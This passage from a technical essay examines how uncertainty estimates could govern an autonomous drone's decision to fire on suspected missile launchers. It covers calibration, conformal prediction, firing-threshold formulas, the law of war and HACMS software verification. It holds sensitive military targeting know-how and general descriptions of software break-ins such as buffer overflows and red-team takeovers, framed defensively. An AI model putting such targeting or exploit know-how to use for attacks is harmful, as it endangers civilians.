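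A more flexible correction, isotonic regression, replaces the single number with a rising curve that maps each confidence level to the accuracy seen in validation. Studies of it have had conflicting results. Argüello Ron and colleagues fitted corrections on simulated images and tested them on real ones. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error of a terrain classifier by 82%, while temperature scaling made that of the outlining software 18 times worse. Zhang and Su also found that isotonic regression further improved calibration on their infrared images, but Lee and Kim found that it did little for radar images of vehicles and sometimes made calibration worse. A buyer would therefore have to test each correction on the network in question. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) also warn, in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, that good calibration on validation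 data doesn't guarantee good calibration in new conditions.

*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant called Venn-Abers calibration, which gives a range instead of one number. The software fits the isotonic curve twice, once as if the new truck were a launcher and once as if it were not, and reads a probability from each curve. The two probabilities nearly agree when there are thousands of calibration pictures, because one extra truck hardly moves the curve. They may be far apart when there are few pictures, so an operator might see "55% to 85%" and know that the figure is based on little evidence.

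### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

These corrections all start from one network's score, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble can partly separate them. Engineers train several networks, say five, on the same task from different random starting weights. Each network scores the new picture, and the software averages the scores.

The disagreement between the networks is informative. Suppose two networks both give "launcher" a score of 0.5. They agree that the picture is ambiguous, which suggests noise. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but now the networks have learned different things from the same data, which suggests a lack of knowledge. A common measure of this is

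disagreement = H(average score) − average of H(each score),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 for a score of 0 or 1. The first pair has a disagreement of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second pair it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Averaging also makes scores less extreme. This helps when the individual networks are overconfident, but it can otherwise leave the ensemble underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found such underconfidence in forecasts of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, and temperature scaling afterwards largely fixed it. Running five networks on a drone also takes about five times the computing of running one, and because all five learn from the same pictures, they can all agree on the same wrong answer.

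Bayesian methods start from a similar idea. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, though many other values would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian network instead has a probability distribution over the weights w, given the training data D, and averages its predictions over that distribution:

p(label | picture, D) = ∫ p(label | picture, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference gives each weight an average value and a spread, and the software draws several complete sets of weights for each picture. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) describes a chip for search-and-rescue drones that does something similar for the last layer only, which limits the extra computing. Monte Carlo dropout is simpler. Dropout switches off random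 units in the network during training. If the software keeps doing this in use, ten runs on the same picture will give different answers, and their variance serves as the measure of uncertainty.

These approximations can miss much of the real uncertainty. Krishnan and Tickoo explain that such methods tend to describe only one region of plausible weights, which can leave a network overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) compared a Bayesian network with an ensemble at recognising how a radio signal encodes information. When the Bayesian network was wrong, it was overconfident even with a clear signal, whereas the ensemble still indicated uncertainty.

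Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested Monte Carlo dropout on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They trained classifiers without one of the three types and checked whether the unfamiliar ships got higher uncertainty than the familiar ones. On their scale, 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Even the best of six models scored between 49% and 52% with dropout, whichever type was left out. The test put the method at a disadvantage, because the researchers used dropout only in a small final part of each network. A different measure, the distance between a ship's internal features and the average features of each known type, reached 88% for tankers in one data set but only 48% in the other, so testing on the first data set alone would have made the measure look much more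 reliable than it was.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, such as {launcher, crane}, that is guaranteed to contain the true label at a rate the user chooses. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even an inaccurate one. Temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian approximations come with no guarantee. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Venn-Abers calibration is an extension of it.

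*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm:

1. Collect n labelled calibration cases that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits picture x. A simple choice is one minus the classifier's softmax score for y.
3. Compute this score for the true label of every calibration case.
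4. Choose an error rate α and sort the n scores. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new picture, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new truck contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives "launcher" 0.55, "crane" 0.35 and "bus" 0.10, the set is {launcher, crane}.

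The proof takes only a few lines. Add the new truck's true label to the 99 calibration cases, and there are 100 scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true label. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

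where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the sets are useful, since a set that lists every label always contains the true one. When Argüello Ron and colleagues applied the standard method to their terrain classifier, it returned all the classes every time. An adaptive version, which adjusts the error rate as it runs, gave smaller sets, but it needs feedback on whether its recent sets were right, which a robot in a collapsed building would seldom get. A poor choice of score also makes the sets uninformative, as *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) notes that conformal prediction doesn't distinguish between noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge, so a large set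 doesn't show which is the cause.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. With any particular set of 99 calibration cases, coverage will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. More importantly, the guarantee does not apply to each vehicle or each type of vehicle. The prediction sets could omit the right label for all 10 launchers in the drone's area and still contain it for 90% of the 1,000 vehicles. At a 2022 workshop about AI in the US Army, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth noted that with 95% coverage overall, a group that makes up less than 5% of the cases might have no coverage at all. Without further assumptions, a useful guarantee for every individual case is impossible in general, according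 to proofs cited in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

Average coverage can be especially misleading for the cases that someone acts on. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 vehicles get a set that contains only "launcher", and 9 of those 60 are launchers. If the sets for the other 940 vehicles contain the right label 891 times, the total is 900 out of 1,000, which meets a 90% guarantee. But a drone that attacked whenever the set contained only "launcher" would be wrong 51 times out of 60. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) presents methods that control the error rate among the selected cases.

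The guarantee also requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that shuffling them all together would not change their joint probabilities. Cases drawn at random from one pool meet this requirement, but it fails if the calibration pictures were taken in summer and the mission is in winter, or if 99 calibration frames show one truck and the new picture shows another. If a vehicle's type is missing from the list of labels, no set of known labels can contain the right answer. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) describes prediction sets for radar target recognition in which unknown targets can appear, built using only a small amount of measured data.

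Another gap is that some methods for object detectors cover only the objects the detector finds, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A bus the detector misses gets no prediction set, so the miss can't count as an error.

Calibrating each group separately is a partial remedy. Engineers could take 99 pictures of launchers, find the 90th smallest score, and include "launcher" in a new set whenever its score is at or below that threshold. If they did the same for every other label, at least 90% of objects of each type would get a set that includes the correct label. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) uses separate thresholds for different kinds of image search because a single threshold covered them unevenly.

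Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own, at least 9 for an error rate of 10% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the prediction set has to include every label. Groups can also overlap, since a truck may be both under netting and in snow. Roth presented an algorithm at the workshop that handles overlapping groups, provided that someone specifies them in advance. Even then, the guarantee limits how often the prediction set for a launcher omits the correct label, but not how often the label "launcher" is wrong, which also depends on how rare launchers are in the area.

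### Conformal alerts for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a military problem where the group that matters is clear. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour nobody knows yet, and they need a warning before the aircraft exceeds a safe limit. The researchers, from Stanford University and the US Air Force, wanted alerts that would come at least 0.25 seconds ahead and miss no more than a chosen share of the flights that become unsafe.

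The researchers ran simulations with a simplified model of an aircraft from members of the Air Force's test pilot school. In each run the pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration due to gravity. The researchers varied the aircraft's unknown properties at random until they had 50 unsafe runs and a number of safe ones.

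The monitor uses the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second later. It then compares the prediction with the stored runs and computes

s = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe state) − (squared distance to the nearest safe state).

A low score means danger. The conformal step sets the threshold from the scores of the 50 unsafe runs. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, since 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. The pilot can also watch a single number that rises with the risk and abort when it exceeds the chosen miss rate.

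Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from 10 different sets of runs and tested it on 500 new ones. The share of unsafe runs that it missed stayed below the chosen maximum, as the theory predicts, and it still gave few false alarms. It beat simpler versions that left out the prediction step or looked only at the current acceleration. A monitor that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it directly with the acceleration limit did better. However, this requires a limit that engineers can write as a simple formula, and the researchers designed their method for cases where that isn't possible.

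The test runs came from the same simulator as the calibration runs, so the results are good evidence that the mathematics works under its own assumptions. No real aircraft flew, and no pilot responded to an alert. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so a real pilot would probably need an earlier warning, which would be harder to give accurately. The guarantee would hold on a real flight only if the aircraft's properties were like a random draw from the simulated range.

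The study does show a good way to choose the group. Its guarantee applies to the flights that become unsafe, however rare they are, so a large number of safe flights can't hide the misses. In the same way, engineers could calibrate the launcher drone on vehicles that are not launchers, to limit the share of them it flags. A limit of 1% would still allow about 10 false alarms among the 990 other vehicles in the area, as many as there are launchers. A limit of 0.1% would need at least 999 calibration pictures of such vehicles, taken in conditions like those of the mission.

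## When uncertainty estimates fail, and how they should govern the decision to fire

A classifier's test results can mislead even if the test pictures differ from the mission only in the mix of vehicles. Suppose engineers test the launcher drone's classifier on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles. It flags 475 of the launchers (95%) and 5 of the others (1%), so about 99% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The drone's area, however, contains 10 launchers and 990 other vehicles. There the classifier flags 9.5 launchers and 9.9 other vehicles on average, so only 49% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The drop is due to the base rate, the share of all vehicles that are launchers, which is 50% in the test and 1% in the drone's area.

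Confidence scores go wrong in the same way. If a score is calibrated on the balanced test set, Bayes' rule converts it to the field:

odds in the field = odds in the test × (10 / 990).

A truck that scores 99% has 99 to 1 odds of being a launcher under test conditions, but only even odds, or a 50% chance, in the drone's area. It would need a score of about 99.99% to have a 99% chance of being a launcher there.

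This correction is easy if the base rate is known, but in a real operation nobody knows it. If the area holds 2 launchers instead of 10, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers falls from 49% to 16%. The same drop occurs during a mission once the drone has destroyed eight of ten launchers. The correction also assumes that launchers and other vehicles look as they did in the tests.

### New scenes and viewing angles

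In another of Shaya's experiments with the 40 civilian vehicle models, a network learned from radar images of two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles in held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. With the background blanked out in training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering the network's accuracy there. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better (16.8%).

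Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the angles in the training data. With the same amount of training data, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

Such drops in accuracy would be less dangerous if the drone's confidence also fell, because it could then hold fire. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well different methods lower confidence when accuracy falls. It applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to standard photographs at five strengths. Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion grew. On a quarter of the distorted versions of one set of small photographs, an ordinary network had a calibration error of 0.288 or more. The corresponding figure was 0.180 with temperature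 scaling, which had worked well on the undistorted photographs, and 0.110 for an ensemble of ten networks.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several recent image classifiers, unlike older ones, are underconfident on familiar pictures. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled this error. On a freshly collected version of a standard test set, the calibration error of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. This cancellation is not a dependable safeguard. Temperature scaling fitted on familiar pictures removed the underconfidence, but under the strongest distortions it left one network's calibration error 0.034 higher than with no correction.

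The advantage also seems to depend on pretraining with huge numbers of similar pictures. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the newer networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with the number of mistakes. Infrared pictures of missile launchers are probably more like the skin lesion photographs, since few large public collections of them exist.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as a new hospital scanner or a wildlife camera in a new place. Starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration, and so did using ensembles. For single networks, the most effective step was to add irrelevant pictures (photographs of textures) to the calibration data, about one for every ten relevant ones. The correction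 then lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs. But this step often made calibration worse on familiar inputs, and it tended to harm ensembles.

More recent methods do even better on everyday images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average calibration error of about 2 percentage points on four shifted sets, including sketches and artworks, compared with 3.9 for the same kind of model without tuning. A 2-point error is small at 60% confidence, but a weapon would operate nearer 99%, where it could mean three wrong labels in a hundred instead of one.

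### Unfamiliar objects

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data and to ignore the label if it doesn't. One common method uses the list of numbers that a network computes just before it chooses a label. Similar pictures usually produce similar lists. Engineers measure the distance from each training picture's list to its nearest neighbour and set a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below. The software then marks a new picture as unfamiliar if the distance from its list to the nearest training list exceeds the threshold.

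Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks to recognise ten military vehicles from simulated radar images with heavy noise added, and examined four of the networks closely. The method marked every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise as unfamiliar. It was much less useful on radar images of vehicles:

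| Test images | Marked unfamiliar | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The networks did best on the simulated images, many of which the method would have rejected. On the steep-angle images, the network with the most rejections was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues rightly conclude that unfamiliarity can't be used as a measure of performance, though the marks were of some use. Among the real images from a similar angle, all four networks made more mistakes on those marked unfamiliar. But they also mislabelled 8% to 24% of the images that passed as familiar, far too many for a weapon to rely on this check.

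Results are better where designers can show the system examples of unfamiliar objects in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average false positive rate of 2.5% across five tests of detecting unexpected objects in road scenes. For radar, *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reviews methods for rejecting unknown targets and criticises earlier methods for ignoring how radar waves scatter from a vehicle.

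A classifier can be highly confident about an object of a kind it wasn't trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on genetic sequences from 10 kinds of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 others. Even for the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the labels with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Decoys and disguises

Weather doesn't look for the classifier's weak points, but an enemy does. Suppose the enemy parks 20 dummy launchers in the drone's area, and the classifier flags 95% of them. The average number of false alarms rises from 9.9 to 28.9, and the share of flags that are right falls from 49% to about 25%. A check for unfamiliar inputs would do little to help, because a good decoy resembles the launchers in the training pictures. (An enemy can also attack the model itself, for example by tampering with its training data, which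 is a matter of security.)

The enemy can also disguise real launchers as ordinary trucks. The classifier will then miss more launchers, and the commander may be tempted to lower the threshold to compensate. That would put the drivers of real trucks at greater risk.

Calibration depends on the cases the system encounters, and the enemy chooses some of them. Uncertainty estimates that were well calibrated last month may therefore be unreliable this month, particularly if the enemy has since learned which vehicles the drones attack.

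### Conformal methods that adapt

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each case, the software adjusts the error rate α_t that it uses to build the next set of labels:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the error rate the user wants, γ is a small step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points.

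The long-run error rate approaches α however the cases change, even if an enemy chooses them. After T cases, the gap between the actual error rate and α is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For 1,000 vehicles and a starting value of 10%, that is about 9 percentage points, so the guarantee allows an error rate of up to about 19%. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the sets vary more from case to case. The errors could also cluster, for instance in the first minutes after the drone reaches a snow-covered valley.

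Like the search-and-rescue robots, the launcher drone would seldom get the feedback the method needs. Someone might examine a wreck days later, but nobody would check the hundreds of trucks the drone left alone. Tomsett and colleagues expect the same difficulty in coalition operations, where forces may collect plenty of data but lack the time and people to label it.

### A threshold for firing

Even a perfectly calibrated probability leaves open when to fire. Let p be the probability that a truck is a launcher. Count the harm of leaving a launcher alone as 1, and the harm of attacking the wrong vehicle as H. The expected harm of attacking is then (1 − p)H and the expected harm of holding fire is p. Attacking is better only when (1 − p)H is less than p, which means

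p > H / (H + 1).

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed launcher (H = 99), the drone should fire only when the probability p that the vehicle is a launcher is above 0.99. If H is 9, the threshold is 0.9. A vehicle that the drone has flagged once has a 49% chance of being a launcher, so firing on a single flag makes sense only if H is below 0.96, which would mean counting the death of an innocent driver as less bad than a missed launcher.

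Small errors in p matter a lot near a high threshold. If the drone fires when its stated probability is 99% but the true probability is 95%, the expected harm of attacking is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, about five times that of holding fire. Checking for such errors takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that labels above the threshold are right at least 99% of the time, testers need to check 299 of them in conditions like those of the mission and find no mistakes.

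The formula also assumes that holding fire means losing the target. If there is an 80% chance of attacking the launcher later, the expected harm of waiting falls to 0.2p and the threshold for H = 99 rises from 0.99 to 0.998. The formula leaves out the harm to bystanders, who may die even if the target is a real launcher.

Whoever chooses the firing threshold also sets H, whether they mean to or not. An engineer who chooses 0.9 because it gave good test results has in effect decided that a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed launcher. Reed, in *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), proposes that commanders set the required certainty in advance for each category of military action. This is better than leaving it to the engineer, since commanders know more about what a launcher could do and who lives nearby. But a commander whose troops are under missile fire has a strong reason to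 pick a low H, and the truck drivers have no say. A minimum set above the commander's level would limit how low H could go.

### Doubt and the law of war

The law may not allow this kind of trade at all. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, a person who may or may not be a civilian "shall be considered to be a civilian" in case of doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Whether a heavy truck is such an object is debatable, but the presumption about persons covers its driver.

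A literal reading of the rule would forbid nearly every attack, because some doubt almost always remains. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. The United States never ratified the protocol, but since July 2023 DoD's *Law of War Manual* has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. None of these texts defines the permitted level of doubt as a percentage.

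The presumption and the formula conflict most clearly when a target is very valuable. If a launcher might carry a nuclear warhead, missing it could be as bad as killing an innocent driver, or far worse. H would then be 1 or less, and the formula would permit an attack at p = 0.5. Under the presumption, a launcher's value is not evidence that this truck is a launcher. A separate rule, proportionality, weighs military advantage against the expected harm to civilians near a lawful target. Some lawyers nevertheless think that what counts as reasonable certainty depends partly on the stakes. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued along these lines in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019).

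The safest way to combine the legal standard with H is to treat the standard as a minimum and use H only to raise it. The launcher drone would fail even a lenient legal standard if it fired on single flags, because more than half of the vehicles it attacked would be the wrong ones.

### Holding fire, looking again and asking a human

A drone can take a classifier's low confidence into account only if the classifier reports it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its uncertainty exceeds acceptable bounds or its operating assumptions no longer hold. Otherwise the planner may receive only the label "launcher" and treat it as fact.

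Holding fire is the simplest response. It carries little risk for bystanders, but the launcher may fire its missile and drive off.

A second look can help greatly if its errors are independent of those in the first. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 95, because the classifier flags 95% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles. One flag raises the probability from 1% to 49%, and a second raises it to 98.9%, just short of the threshold for H = 99. But independence is unlikely. If the false alarms are all cranes with folded booms, the classifier will flag the same cranes again, and further looks will leave the probability at 49%.

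The second look should therefore differ from the first, for example by using radar as well as infrared. Shaya's results suggest choosing a viewing angle close to one in the training data. A second model is less useful if it learned from the same images. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), whose company builds automation for aerospace and energy, accept a model's confidence as useful evidence but would not use it as the final safety check, since it "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging".

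A human operator may have information that the drone lacks, such as a report that a construction firm is working nearby, but asking takes time and a radio link. The launcher drone would flag about 19 vehicles in 40 minutes, or one every two minutes, which one operator could probably handle. Fifty such drones would send that operator about 24 requests a minute. If the enemy jams the link and no answer comes, the drone must hold fire, because a rule that let it attack after a set wait would treat the operator's silence as approval.

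### Predicting competence before a mission

Some of these problems are easier to handle before take-off, when the supervisor still has time to change the plan. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated surveillance drone that estimates how well it will do. The drone had 60 seconds to visit up to six sites, in calm air or in a wind of about 7 metres per second. Before each mission, the software simulated 25 flights and compared the outcomes with a goal set by the supervisor.

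The score runs from −1 to +1 and takes account of how far each flight exceeds or misses the goal. Suppose the goal is at least three sites, and 20% of the simulated flights reach one site, 20% reach two, 40% reach three and 20% reach four. A flight that just meets the goal counts 1 and one that beats it by a site counts 2, so the successes add up to 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. The failures add up to 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The score is

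(0.8 − 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

The software turns this into the word "fair", meaning roughly an even chance, although 60% of the flights met the goal.

In calm air the drone almost always reached three sites, and it reported "very good" confidence that it would. In wind it reported an even chance of reaching three. It reported "very bad" confidence of reaching four in either condition. A supervisor could use these reports to decide whether to postpone a flight or plan for fewer sites.

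The evidence is still limited. The forecasts came from a simulator, and nobody compared them with real flights. Even if all 25 simulated flights succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. No human supervisors took part, though Conlon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar reports improved people's decisions about ground robots. The simulations took about 47 seconds, nearly as long as the mission, and a change in the weather could make the result out of date. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop to reassess, as a ground robot can, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

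The drone also assessed only its flying. A commander would want to know how many vehicles the launcher drone is likely to flag by mistake. To simulate that, the software would need the number and types of vehicles in the area.

### Attaching uncertainty to all military data

Reed, a US Air Force major, would go much further and have a military standard require every piece of data in a digital system to carry a measure of its uncertainty. This would include data from systems without AI, such as the fault codes that a mechanic reads from an F-16, because a model might use them later. Software would then combine the uncertainties at each step. If a result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with small independent errors u₁, u₂ and so on, the standard formula is

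u(y)² = (∂y/∂x₁)² u₁² + (∂y/∂x₂)² u₂² + ….

Each derivative measures how strongly the result responds to that input.

Reed gives an example of a decision rule for a catalogue of objects in space. If a model identifies an object in sensor data with more than 95% confidence, it updates the catalogue automatically. Between 75% and 95%, it checks intercepted signals for a match or sends the result to a human to verify. The rule is clear, easy to audit and suitable for a catalogue, where someone can correct a wrong entry the next day, but a weapon would need much higher thresholds.

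The proposal would fill a gap, since the classifier's score is only one of several uncertainties behind an attack. For drone video, Reed lists whether the sensor is accurate, whether the intelligence that told the operator where to look was sound, and whether the video is uncompromised. If these had independent probabilities of 95%, 90% and 99%, the chance that all three hold would be about 85%, before counting the classifier's own mistakes.

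But the figures are not equally reliable. Engineers can measure a sensor's accuracy on a test range, whereas the 99% for the video would be a guess about what an enemy can do, and it would look just as precise on the display. The independence of the video and the intelligence is also doubtful, because an enemy who can alter the video might also have planted the false intelligence.

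## What secure software can prove and what it leaves open

Explanations, uncertainty estimates and mission limits all depend on secure software, but engineers can't measure the chance that an enemy has got into the drone's software the way they can measure a sensor's accuracy on a test range. An intruder who controlled the launcher drone's software could change a score of 0.40 to 0.99 before it reached the release logic, put a convincing heat map on the operator's display and replace the coordinates of the box. Even if the classifier were well calibrated and its explanations faithful, the operator would no longer be seeing the classifier's output.

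### Keeping intruders out and containing them

Many break-ins start when a program writes outside the memory it should use. Suppose the drone's radio software sets aside 256 bytes for each incoming message and never checks the length. A 300-byte message then overwrites the next 44 bytes of memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well may take over the program. A program has memory safety if it can never read or write outside the memory meant for the data it is handling. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) emphasizes parsers, the routines that turn incoming messages and files into data a program can use, and links roughly 80% of the flaws in a large public catalogue to them.

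Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software meets a written specification. Part of the specification for the drone's release logic might be

release(x, y, t) = yes ⇒ 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 40, for all x, y and t,

where x and y are the reported position in kilometres and t is the time in minutes. Testing can't establish this. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, they have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. A proof instead follows the program's logic with symbols in place of numbers.

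Trying to prove that software meets its specification can also expose cases that nobody would think to test. Suppose the programmers wrote the check as "refuse if x is below 0 or above 10". Computer arithmetic includes a value called "not a number", which can result from dividing zero by zero, and every "above" or "below" comparison with it is false. If a navigation fault set x to this value, the check would not refuse, and the weapon could fire anywhere. The proof would fail on this case because the code does not meet the specification there.

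Separation limits the damage after a break-in. Engineers divide the software into partitions, each with its own memory, which can exchange data only through channels that the designers allow. An intruder in the camera software then can't alter the release logic.

Anti-tamper measures protect against someone who holds the hardware, for example by encrypting storage or using a sensor that erases the keys when somebody opens the case. Supply-chain control covers everything a weapon's makers get from elsewhere, including chips, borrowed code, updates and the images used to train a classifier. Digital signatures let the drone check that nobody has altered an update since its maker signed it, but they can't rule out malicious code from the maker itself.

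### The HACMS programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS, 2012–2017) tried these methods on real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the researchers focused on remote attacks because one flaw can expose many vehicles at once. They assumed that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including all its source code.

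The programme began by testing the unmodified vehicles to set a baseline. A red team, meaning experts hired to attack a system as an enemy would, spent six weeks on each vehicle and found serious flaws in all of them. They connected to a hobby quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The attackers came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016).

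HACMS was feasible largely because a verified kernel already existed. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls every program's access to memory and the processor. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers proved that everything the code can do is something the specification allows:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

A further proof shows that the kernel enforces separation, so a program can't change another program's data without permission. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more and some 480,000 lines of proof.

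In the first 18-month phase, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of new software, much of it in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the software was memory safe and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that every valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller. This proof does not cover jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break into the quadcopter.

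Real aircraft also contain software that nobody has time to rewrite, so in the second phase the researchers added an ordinary Linux system with a camera application and used seL4 to confine it to its own partition. This time they gave the red team full administrator rights inside that partition. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

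The methods also worked on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter with room for two optional pilots. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to cyberattack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, but the red team quickly reached its flight-control computer. After the engineers rebuilt the software, the red team's attacks failed, first from outside and then from inside the camera partition. Attacks in flight also failed, and the two test pilots aboard noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

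In the final phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area. They then showed that neither malware loaded by a dishonest mechanic nor malware preinstalled in a camera module could make the helicopter leave that area. In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, where nobody broke into it, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team.

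This is unusually good evidence for computer security, because the red team had six weeks both before and after the changes. The attacks also complement the proofs, because a determined attacker may find a false assumption in the proofs.

The launcher drone would gain less than the helicopter did, because the helicopter could fly safely without its camera application, while the drone relies on its camera software to identify launchers. An intruder confined to that software's partition could not move the box or extend the 40 minutes, but could label every truck in the box a launcher.

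### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is frank about the gaps. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works as modelled and that nobody has tampered with it. They leave out about 340 lines of low-level code (on one family of processors) and about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. They also assume that no device misbehaves when it writes to memory directly, without going through the processor. Fast camera interfaces often write to memory this way, so a drone's designers would have to verify the camera's driver too.

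The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, in which a program reveals information by how long it takes to run. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, according to seL4's *Summit 2026 Abstracts*.

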